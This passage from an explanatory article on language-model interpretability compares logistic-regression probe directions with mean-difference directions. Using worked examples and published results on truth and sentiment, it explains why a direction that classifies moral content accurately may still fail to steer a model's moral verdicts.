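# Moral probe directions that classify accurately but do not steer a language model's verdicts

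## Reading a moral direction and pushing on it

A language model turns the text it receives into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its next word from them. These vectors often carry moral information, so a simple classifier called a probe can use them to predict whether the text described a morally good or bad act. Every linear probe defines a direction, the line along which its prediction changes fastest. In steering, an experimenter adds that direction to the vectors in the middle of the model's computation and checks how the model's moral answer changes. A direction can classify moral content accurately and still fail to change the model's verdicts.

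In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives a model a few hundred short descriptions of conduct, some like "She found a wallet and returned it" and others like "She found a wallet and kept it". A probe separates the two kinds almost perfectly, even for acts absent from its training data. The researcher then gives the model the story of the kept wallet, adds the probe's direction to the model's activations to push them toward "returned", and asks, "Was this acceptable?" The probe's output flips, but the model still answers "No" with nearly the same probability as before.

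### From sentences to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model). Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer makes two additions to it, which Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, set out in essentially this form:

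$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms the result. The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream activation. It usually holds several thousand numbers. A direction is another vector in the same space, normally scaled to length one. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

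One sentence therefore yields many hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and the experimenter has to choose which to read. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the one at "wallet" in "She found a wallet and kept it" cannot encode that she kept it. Most studies read the last token for this reason. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends each true or false statement. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose the layer in advance, taking one a little before the middle of each model.

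The experimenter runs the model on each sentence, records the hidden state $h_i$ at the chosen layer and token, and stores it with a label $y_i$, say 1 for an acceptable act and 0 for an unacceptable one. The probe direction can reflect any systematic difference between the two groups. If every acceptable sentence contains "returned" and every unacceptable one "kept", a probe can classify them correctly just by detecting the verb.

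Careful studies use minimal pairs to limit this. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and changes the first word to "Mocking". The two versions of each pair have the same length and differ in one to three tokens. The study kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the intended version as the better one and at least four identified the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none). What an accurate probe detects still depends on the contrast in its training data. A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of conduct and contains the word "morally". A direction could respond to any of these, so the study also includes pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence.

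### Two recipes for a direction

The usual probe is logistic regression. It assigns each hidden state a score $w^\top h_i + b$ and turns the score into a probability $p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training searches for the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

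The bracketed term penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and the last term keeps the weights small. The probe direction is $w/\lVert w\rVert$. The loss uses hidden states and labels but not the model's answer, so minimising it produces a probe that predicts the labels well but doesn't guarantee that the direction influences the answer.

High accuracy alone also does not single out one direction. A moral dataset may have a few hundred examples while the hidden state has several thousand dimensions. Unless the points are arranged in a degenerate way, some flat boundary then separates the training classes perfectly whatever the labels are, and so do infinitely many others with different weight vectors. Marks and Tegmark, and also Sadeghi and Becker, point out that logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights tends toward the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.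 This is a sensible choice for classification, but it comes from the training procedure. Accuracy on unseen sentences, or the AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance), narrows the options but still leaves more than one.

The mean-difference direction needs no training. It is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other:

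$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of examples in each class. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built on this vector a mass-mean probe. Other researchers call the method difference-in-means, or contrastive activation addition when they use the vector for steering.

The word "contrastive" refers to the data. A contrastive direction comes from paired prompts that differ in the property of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates two formats. One pairs free text, such as a sentence about being happy because the sun is out with one about being unhappy because of rain. The other repeats a multiple-choice question word for word and changes only the answer letter at the end. For $n$ pairs with hidden states $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$,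 the average paired difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

This is the mean difference, because pairing doesn't change the arithmetic. Pairing helps by guiding the choice of sentences. If both sentences in each pair mention the same wallet and the same finder, those features largely cancel. In the multiple-choice format, the answer letter cancels only if "A" and "B" stand for the approving answer equally often. Other contrastive methods differ from a mean over many pairs. Braun describes an early one that subtracts the hidden states of a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate".

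The probe direction and the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ are both valid summaries of the same labelled vectors, but they usually point in different directions. The probe gives less weight to features that vary widely within a class, while $\Delta\mu$ ignores that variation.

### Turning a verdict into a number

Steering may shift a moral answer without flipping it, so experiments measure a verdict score. With "Yes" as the approving word and "No" as the disapproving one, and $z$ for a logit,

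$$V = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

The two expressions agree because converting logits to probabilities exponentiates both and divides them by the same constant. If the kept wallet gives $V=-2.0$, "No" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Yes". If steering raises $V$ to $-1.9$, the ratio drops to about 6.7, but the change would not show in the printed answer.

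*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) applies this score to moral dilemmas. Liga and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of 14 approving words ("justified", "right") and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones, which makes the result less dependent on one pair of words. Both scores measure how likely the model is to use certain words, so a push that makes "Yes" more likely whatever the question will also raise $V$ for the wallet example. Reversing the question ("Was this unacceptable?") is a simple way to check for this.

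### What each operation can show

Reading a direction $v$ means computing the score

$$s = v^\top h$$

and comparing it with the labels. The model's computation stays untouched. If the score separates returned from kept wallets on new sentences, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes them, in a form a linear classifier can extract. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify this as evidence of association. It leaves open whether anything downstream depends on the information.

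Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When $v$ is the unit-length probe direction, the push raises the probe's score by exactly $\alpha$, whatever the model then does. The probe's output therefore flips in the wallet case, but this is not evidence about the verdict. Yu and colleagues add the vector at one layer and at every token, while Sadeghi and Becker scale the push to the length of the hidden state and begin at the last token of the prompt. A large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

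Successful steering supports the claim that the push is enough to change the verdict under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the model ordinarily reaches its verdict through that direction. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle, which may mix several concepts or use a route the model does not normally take. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about causal interventions in general, which can succeed as manipulations without supporting a proposed account of the unmodified computation. A stricter notion is a causally used variable, which is information in the hidden state that, when changed, alters the verdict through the model's normal computation.

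Ablation removes a direction. For a unit-length $\hat v$,

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

so the new hidden state has no component along $\hat v$. A single removal may not last, since later layers can write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projects a direction found at layer 40 out of all 80 layers of a model, with a random direction as the control. If the verdict score collapses after such a removal, and random removals leave it alone, the verdict needed that component on those prompts.

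A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. The moral information may also lie along other directions, in which case the removal was incomplete. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists full removal of the concept among the assumptions that probing studies tend to leave unstated. The model may also be redundant. If several components each carry enough information to set the verdict, changing one can flip it, but removing that one has little effect because the others remain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a single-block model that neither sufficiency under patching nor necessity under ablation bounds the other without further assumptions. Its ablations edit weights rather than hidden states, but the argument from redundancy also applies to hidden states. According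 to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity only on a given distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a given context.

Activation patching needs no direction. The experimenter runs the model on prompt $A$ (the returned wallet), saves a hidden state, and writes it into the run on prompt $B$ (the kept wallet):

$$h_t^{(\ell)}(B) \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)}(A)$$

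*Decoded but Unused* expresses the effect as the fraction of the natural gap that the copied state recovers:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{patched}} - V_B}{V_A - V_B}$$

If the returned wallet scores $3$, the kept wallet $-2$ and the patched run $0.5$, then $R = 2.5/5 = 0.5$. This fraction is unstable when the two unpatched runs have similar scores, so Konrad and colleagues report it only for dilemmas where those scores differ by at least 2 logits.

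A high $R$ supports the claim that the copied state carries a difference sufficient to move the verdict, but it does not identify that difference. The state from the returned wallet carries the verb and the tone as well as the moral standing of the act. At the final token after the last layer, the copied state already determines the answer, so $R$ equals 1 by construction. Patching is therefore informative about moral content only at points where the model has not finished computing the verdict.

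### A poor direction or unused information

The failed push on the wallet story has two quite different explanations, and most of the disagreement over probes and steering is about which one applies.

The probe may have supplied a poor direction. The hidden state might hold moral information that the verdict depends on, while the probe's weight vector points mostly in other directions. Suppose the verdict score rises by 3 for each unit of movement along some direction $u$ and does not respond to movement perpendicular to $u$. A unit push at 80 degrees to $u$ then raises the score by $3\cos 80^\circ \approx 0.5$. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a vector at that angle can still classify the training sentences perfectly. A different method applied to the same hidden states could find a direction closer to $u$.

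Alternatively, the later layers may not use the hidden state's distinction between returned and kept wallets when they compute the answer to this question. A hidden state feeds many possible continuations and can hold much information that doesn't affect the next word. If so, a better method of extracting the distinction will not help steer the verdict.

The obvious first test is to steer with a direction computed another way, such as the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. If $\Delta\mu$ moves the verdict and the probe direction doesn't, at comparable side effects, the probe's failure is more likely due to a poor direction. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern for truthfulness and sentiment, where steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference than to the best probe. Even so, $\Delta\mu$ may work because it captures something that merely accompanies moral approval in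 the data, such as pleasantness.

If both recipes fail, the model may encode the information without using it. Moral research has at least one apparent case of this. *Shingeki no Features* reports that sympathetic and condemning tellings of a dilemma can be distinguished from the hidden state, but steering along their mean difference recovers under 5% of the gap in judgment. Both recipes could also fail because the push was too weak, because it came at the wrong layer or token, or because the relevant information occupies several dimensions and no single direction captures it.

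Patching the whole hidden state helps to distinguish these cases. If copying the entire state at the chosen layer and token doesn't change the verdict, a better direction at the same place is unlikely to change it either. The model could still be using the information elsewhere, since other tokens may also encode the story of the kept wallet. If the full patch changes the verdict but the moral directions do not, the state contains something that affects the verdict, and the remaining question is whether it is moral.

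## Why the best classifier can be a poor steering direction

A probe can supply a poor steering direction because its accuracy depends on avoiding noise as well as on picking up the difference between the classes. In a hidden state, the directions that best achieve these two aims can be very different. How different they are depends on the mean difference $m=\mu_1-\mu_0$ and the within-class covariance $S$, a matrix of how hidden states vary among examples with the same label. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the variances of single coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

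### The covariance correction

Suppose the hidden states for acceptable acts and for unacceptable acts each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $S$. The best score for telling the classes apart is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid 1)}{p(h\mid 0)} = -\tfrac12 (h-\mu_1)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (h-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

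Both products contain the term $h^\top S^{-1}h$. It cancels because $S$ is the same in both, and the remainder is linear in $h$:

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid 1)}{p(h\mid 0)} = m^\top S^{-1}h + \text{constant}$$

The best weight vector is therefore $w^* = S^{-1}m$, the Fisher discriminant. Under these assumptions, Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score has a higher AUROC, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data.

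The same answer comes out without the Gaussian assumption if "best" means the widest separation relative to the spread. A score $w^\top h$ puts the class means $w^\top m$ apart and has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top S w}$ within each class. The ratio

$$d'(w) = \frac{w^\top m}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}$$

is largest at $w = S^{-1}m$. For Gaussian classes it also fixes the AUROC, which equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $m$ that lie where examples of one class spread widely and enlarges the parts that lie where they hardly vary.

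### An example in two dimensions

Take a hidden state with only two coordinates. The moral coordinate is on average 1 higher for acceptable acts. The nuisance coordinate has the same average in both classes, so $m = (1, 0)$. Within each class the moral coordinate has variance 1, the nuisance coordinate has standard deviation 0.2, and their correlation is 0.9. The covariance between them is $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, which gives

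$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.18\\ 0.18 & 0.04\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}m \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier puts 4.5 times as much weight on the nuisance coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes, as on the moral coordinate, because the nuisance coordinate predicts the random variation in the moral one with a slope of $0.18/0.04 = 4.5$. Subtracting 4.5 times the nuisance reading removes 81% of the within-class variance and leaves the gap between the class averages at 1. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.44, $d'$ rises from 1 to 2.29, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

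Scaled to unit length, the classifier direction is $(0.22, -0.98)$. A unit push along it raises the moral coordinate by 0.22, compared with 1 for a unit push along $m$. Most of the push goes into the nuisance coordinate, which moves by almost five of its standard deviations. If the verdict depends only on the moral coordinate, the classifier direction steers less than a quarter as well as $m$, despite its much better AUROC.

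Equal length is only one way to make the pushes comparable. Marks and Tegmark scale each push so that it moves the probe's own score from one class's average to the other's. In this example, that rule shortens the classifier's push to 0.22, which moves the moral coordinate by only 0.05, while the push along $m$ still has length 1. Part of any measured gap between two steering directions can therefore come from the scaling rule.

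### Where the correlation comes from

Marks and Tegmark describe how this geometry can arise in a language model. The model represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and another feature along a direction $\theta_f$ that is not perpendicular to $\theta_t$, and the statements vary in that feature independently of whether they are true. In the wallet stories, the other feature might be formality, if the model represented it along a direction close to the one for acceptability. Even if formal tellings were as common for returned wallets as for kept ones, each change in formality would still shift the moral coordinate a little.

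A probe trained on such data turns away from $\theta_t$ until it is nearly perpendicular to $\theta_f$, because formality then has little effect on its score. The same happens in the two-dimensional example, where within-class variation is greatest along $(0.98, 0.18)$, 10 degrees from $m$, and the classifier lies at 88 degrees to that axis. The mean difference $m$ stays on the moral coordinate because the two classes are equally formal on average. If one class contained more formal texts, $m$ would point partly along formality.

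Marks and Tegmark's illustration uses hypothetical data, so it shows only that such a case is possible. They suspect such cases are typical because of the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions and so cannot keep all of them perpendicular.

The mass-mean probe uses both directions. It scores new examples from the training distribution with $m^\top S^{-1}h$, but drops the correction on other datasets and scores with $m^\top h$. The example suggests why. If the nuisance correlation vanished in a new dataset, the classifier's AUROC would drop from 0.95 to 0.70, and if the correlation changed sign, to 0.65. The plain mean difference would stay at 0.76 in both cases. A probe's high accuracy can therefore depend on noise correlations specific to one set of prompts.

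### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, separate two objects that this practice confuses. A pattern $a$ describes how a signal $s$ appears in the measurements, and a filter $w$ describes how to recover an estimate $\hat s$ of the signal from them:

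$$h = a\,s + \varepsilon \qquad\text{(pattern)}, \qquad\qquad \hat s = w^\top h \qquad\text{(filter)}$$

Their simplest example has two channels, one that records the brain signal plus the heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is $(1,-1)$. The pattern is $(1,0)$ because the signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who read the filter as a map of the signal would also look for it at the second channel.

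Haufe and colleagues also prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single filter it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the hidden states, both classes together. For the best classifier this conversion returns the mean difference. With the within-class covariance the result is immediate, since $S\,S^{-1}m = m$. The total covariance adds the spread between the class means, $\Sigma_h = S + \pi(1-\pi)\,mm^\top$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. Sadeghi and Becker show that this addition changes only the length:

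$$\Sigma_h S^{-1} m = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,m^\top S^{-1}m\big)\,m$$

In the worked example, $S$ times $(1,-4.5)$ is $(0.19, 0)$, which points along $m$.

The relation holds with finite data and imperfect training. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal pattern. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, while the patterns they computed from the weights correlated at 0.96 or more. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the converted pattern with the mean difference in two language models, for 150 probes on 25 tasks, and found a median cosine of 0.99. Both were more stable than the weights. Over five training runs of each probe on different parts of its data, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the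 other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences.

A researcher who has a trained probe and the hidden states can thus recover something very close to the mean difference by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance. But steering depends on the signs of the converted vector's entries, which may be unreliable. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion to magnetic brain recordings but interprets only the absolute values, because regularisation and correlated sources can affect the signs.

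### What a push does to the verdict

A pattern describes how hidden states differ between the classes, but steering also depends on how the verdict responds when someone changes the hidden state. Haufe and colleagues make this distinction for neuroscience. When experimenters control brain activity with light and record the resulting behaviour, a model's weights are interpretable only if it predicts the behaviour from the activity.

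For a language model and a small push, calculus supplies that model. Let $V(h)$ be the verdict score as a function of the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, and let $g = \nabla_h V$ be its gradient, the readout gradient. For a push of strength $\alpha$ along a unit direction $u$,

$$V(h + \alpha u) \approx V(h) + \alpha\, g^\top u$$

To first order, the dot product $g^\top u$ decides how well a direction steers. Neither $S$ nor $m$ appears in it.

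In the worked example, the better steering direction depends on $g$. If the verdict rises with the moral coordinate alone, $g = (1, 0)$, and a push along $m$ raises the score by 1, compared with 0.22 for a push along the classifier. If the later layers also lower the verdict as the nuisance coordinate rises, with $g = (1,-1)$, a push along $m$ still raises the score by 1, but a push along the classifier raises it by $0.22 + 0.98$, or 1.19 using unrounded components. With $g = (1, 1)$, a push along the classifier lowers the score by 0.76, the reverse of what the experimenter intended. The hidden states, labels and AUROCs are identical in all three cases, so the geometry of the classes cannot show which direction the model uses.

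One reason to expect gradients to favour the classifier is that the later layers have to extract moral content from the same noisy hidden state as the probe. If they did this as well as a linear reader can, $g$ would be proportional to $S^{-1}m$. With $g = (1,-4.5)$, a unit push along the classifier would raise the verdict by 4.6, and a unit push along $m$ would raise it by 1. Training encourages useful computations, but it does not guarantee that the model filters out this nuisance on these prompts.

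Sadeghi and Becker tested a first-order prediction of this kind for truthfulness and sentiment. They assumed that the gradient is parallel to $m$, so that only the component of a push along $m$ affects behaviour, and they accounted for how large a push each direction allowed within a fixed limit on side effects. Across 14 directions, the correlation between the predicted and measured curves was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For sentiment in two of the models, one intermediate direction steered 1.29 and 1.51 times as strongly as $m$, compared with predictions of 1.12 and 1.19, so some of the push perpendicular to $m$ must have affected behaviour too.

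The gradient in the formula also changes with the prompt, layer and token, and the approximation worsens as the push grows. Along the classifier direction in the example, hidden states of one class have a standard deviation of 0.095, so a unit push moves a state by more than ten standard deviations. A gradient measured at the original state may poorly predict the effect of a push that large.

### A worst-case case for the mean difference

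In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Belrose proves that $m$ has a property no other direction has when the readout gradient is unknown. The proof assumes that the model reads the concept through some unknown linear function $\eta(h) = \beta^\top h + c$, and that $\eta$ predicts the experimenter's labels better than any constant guess would, under a standard kind of classification loss. It assumes no other link between $\eta$ and the labels, which may be noisy or capture a concept slightly different from the model's.

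Therefore $\beta^\top m > 0$. If instead $\beta^\top m \le 0$, the average value of $\eta$ would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing every value of $\eta$ with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, since this doesn't lower the value for positive examples or raise it for negative ones. A constant guess would then do at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

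A push along $m$ therefore raises the output of every such readout. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. If $u$ has any component perpendicular to $m$, some permitted readout has a large enough negative weight on that component that a push along $u$ lowers its output. The gradient $(1, 1)$ in the example is such a readout for the classifier's direction.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, not its size. The product $\beta^\top m$ can be positive but tiny, in which case steering along $m$ shifts the output the right way without changing any answers. The theorem also compares directions by their worst case over every readout that beats a constant, including many that no trained model would have, so a direction with a poor worst case can be better for the model at hand. Belrose notes that when $\beta$ is known, the best push of a given length is along $\beta$.

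The central assumption can also fail in the case that matters most for moral steering, when the later layers do not use the moral information to compute a particular answer. The function that produces the answer then need not predict the moral labels, and the guarantee does not apply. A researcher can get some evidence on this by checking whether the unsteered verdict score predicts the labels better than a constant does.

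### How the penalty changes the probe

Published probes seldom equal $S^{-1}m$ exactly. The strength $\lambda$ of the penalty in logistic regression can swing the direction a long way. At the minimum of the loss in the previous section, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

$$2\lambda w = \frac1n\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

When $\lambda$ is very large the weights are close to zero, so the probe assigns every example nearly the same probability, the share $\pi$ of positive labels. Putting $p_i = \pi$ into the sum gives

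$$w \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\lambda}\,m$$

A heavily penalised logistic probe therefore points along the mean difference. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with the same kind of penalty, and its direction is proportional to $(S + \lambda I)^{-1}m$ when $\lambda$ has suitable units. Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering along the path that this direction follows as $\lambda$ varies. For the two-dimensional example, the table lists the AUROC at several penalties and the effect of a unit push under three readout gradients.

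| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Effect if $g=(1,0)$ | Effect if $g=(1,-1)$ | Effect if $g=(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.22, −0.98) | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.19 | −0.76 |
| 0.01 | (0.27, −0.96) | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.23 | −0.70 |
| 0.1 | (0.61, −0.79) | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.40 | −0.18 |
| 1 | (0.99, −0.17) | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the gradient $(1,-1)$, an intermediate direction steers better than either end. The vectors called "the logistic probe" in two papers can be quite different if their penalties differ.

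With almost no penalty, a probe trained on separable classes approaches the maximum-margin boundary. This boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, so a few unusual sentences can influence it more than the overall covariance does. Let $S$ be the estimated within-class covariance and $m$ the difference between the class means. The usual experiment has fewer examples than dimensions, so $S$ has no inverse and $S^{-1}m$ does not exist. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction of $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}m$ tends toward the part of $m$ that lies outside all the within-class variation in the training set. Every training example of a class has the same score along that direction, so the apparently perfect separation partly reflects the small number of examples.

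A penalty moves the weights closer to the pattern but does not make them equal to it. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, a squared penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, but the penalised weights were still large in an area of the grid that contained no signal.

Many pipelines also standardise each feature before training by dividing it by its standard deviation. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these standard deviations. To apply the trained weights to the original hidden state, the researcher has to divide each weight by its feature's standard deviation. The unpenalised Gaussian solution $S^{-1}m$ is the same with or without standardisation, but the penalised and maximum-margin solutions are not. Under a heavy penalty, the converted direction is $D^{-2}m$, the mean difference with each entry divided by that feature's variance. For example,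 if $m$ is $(1, 1)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, the converted direction is $(1, 25)$, which is 43 degrees from $m$. The maximum-margin direction changes because standardisation alters the distances that define the margin.

### When the two recipes agree

When two classes share a covariance $S$, the optimal classifier is linear, but it is not always the mean difference $m$, as people sometimes say it is. In the worked example, the classes share $S$ exactly, and $m$ still has a lower AUROC than $S^{-1}m$. The mean difference is optimal for every $m$ only if $S$ is spherical, with equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Then $S = \sigma^2 I$ and $S^{-1}m = m/\sigma^2$, which has the same direction as $m$.

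For a particular $m$, the weaker condition that $Sm$ is a multiple of $m$ is enough. Haufe and colleagues say that filters match patterns when the channels are uncorrelated, but this does not guarantee a match when the channels have unequal variances. For example, with uncorrelated noise of variances 1 and 0.04, a mean difference of $(1, 1)$ gives a classifier of $(1, 25)$.

Real hidden states seem far from this condition. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine between probe weights and patterns was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B (73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (77 degrees). The 77-degree angle in the worked example is therefore realistic for these models.

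The cosine between a probe direction and $m$ is easy to compute, and it limits how differently the two can steer. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so their first-order effects on the verdict differ by at most 0.14 times the largest effect of any unit push. If they steer very differently in an experiment, either their effects are small or the pushes are too strong for the linear approximation. If the cosine is low, the two directions may steer similarly or differently, depending on $g$.

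### Converting a readout into a push

The effect of adding a probe's weights to a hidden state also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose someone rescales the nuisance coordinate so that its values are five times as large. To give the same scores as before, the classifier's weights must change from $(1,-4.5)$ to $(1,-0.9)$. Adding the new weights to the hidden state lowers the rescaled coordinate by 0.9, which is 0.18 on the old scale. In the original units, the push has changed from $(1,-4.5)$ to $(1,-0.18)$, although the model and the data are the same. The mean difference avoids this problem because it is a displacement between two hidden states, so its entries change scale along with the coordinates.

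Turning weights into a displacement therefore requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Steering directly with a probe's weights uses the ordinary dot product in whatever coordinates the model has. Multiplying the weights by $S$ uses a different inner product and gives $m$. This choice assumes that the variation within the classes is the right guide to how the hidden state should move.

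Park and colleagues propose a third rule, the causal inner product. As Nadaf (2026) summarises it in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a concept has an unembedding representation, used for probing, and an embedding representation, used for steering by addition, and the causal inner product links the two. The proposal assumes that both representations are linear and that a single inner product connects them. It does not imply that a probe's weights will steer well if an experimenter adds them without converting them first.

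## Probe and mean-difference directions compared on truth, sentiment and other concepts

Most experiments that steer one model with both probe and mean-difference directions involve the truth of statements or the sentiment of reviews. These experiments provide the cleanest direct comparisons because the labels are easy to check and both directions come from the same hidden states. They can show how much the two methods differ when a model represents a concept well, but none measures moral verdicts, so they don't show how large the difference is on moral questions.

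### The first comparisons

Marks and Tegmark first looked for hidden states that influence a true-or-false answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They replaced hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run that had Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the states at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation moved the answer toward "TRUE", so they derived their directions from the hidden states at the punctuation mark.

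A direction fitted only to plain statements about cities could track how predictable a sentence is instead of whether it is true, because truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to these statements correlate at 0.85. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Training on both sets together makes it hard for a probe to use predictability as a substitute for truth. Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes classified about as well as logistic regression, including on unfamiliar datasets, and that mean-difference directions influenced the model's answers more than logistic regression directions did.

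In the same year, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which steers a model toward truthful answers as it writes them. Sadeghi and Becker report that Li and colleagues also found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. Both studies compared two fixed directions at a chosen strength, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from disturbing the model more.

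### Equal detection, unequal steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on a much wider range of concepts. The benchmark samples 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a method gets 144 training texts, half of which contain it. The resulting probe and mean-difference directions are used in exactly the same way, as unit vectors that score a token by a dot product and steer by addition.

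A judge model gives every steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction scores zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on five of ten instructions and score the method on the other five.

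The mean difference was among the best methods for detection, but prompting was the best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the benchmark as showing that a probe direction and a mean-difference direction can detect a concept equally well yet have different effects when used to steer the model. Detection scores are therefore not enough to choose a direction for steering.

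The training data limit what we can conclude about concepts from the steering result. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones, so both directions can pick up differences in style between the two models. Steering along either direction may then change the style as well as the topic. For detection, Wu and colleagues partly control for this with harder test examples, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense.

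### A family of directions at equal disturbance

Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested 14 directions along the path described in the previous section, which runs from the covariance-corrected discriminant to the mean difference $m$ as the penalty $\lambda$ grows. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. This makes penalties comparable across models, since $\tau$ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and several thousand in Gemma. At $\lambda=\tau$, the estimated covariance and a spherical covariance with the same total variance get equal weight.

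For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers. Half of the questions supplied the directions and the other half the tests. The steering effect is the change in the margin

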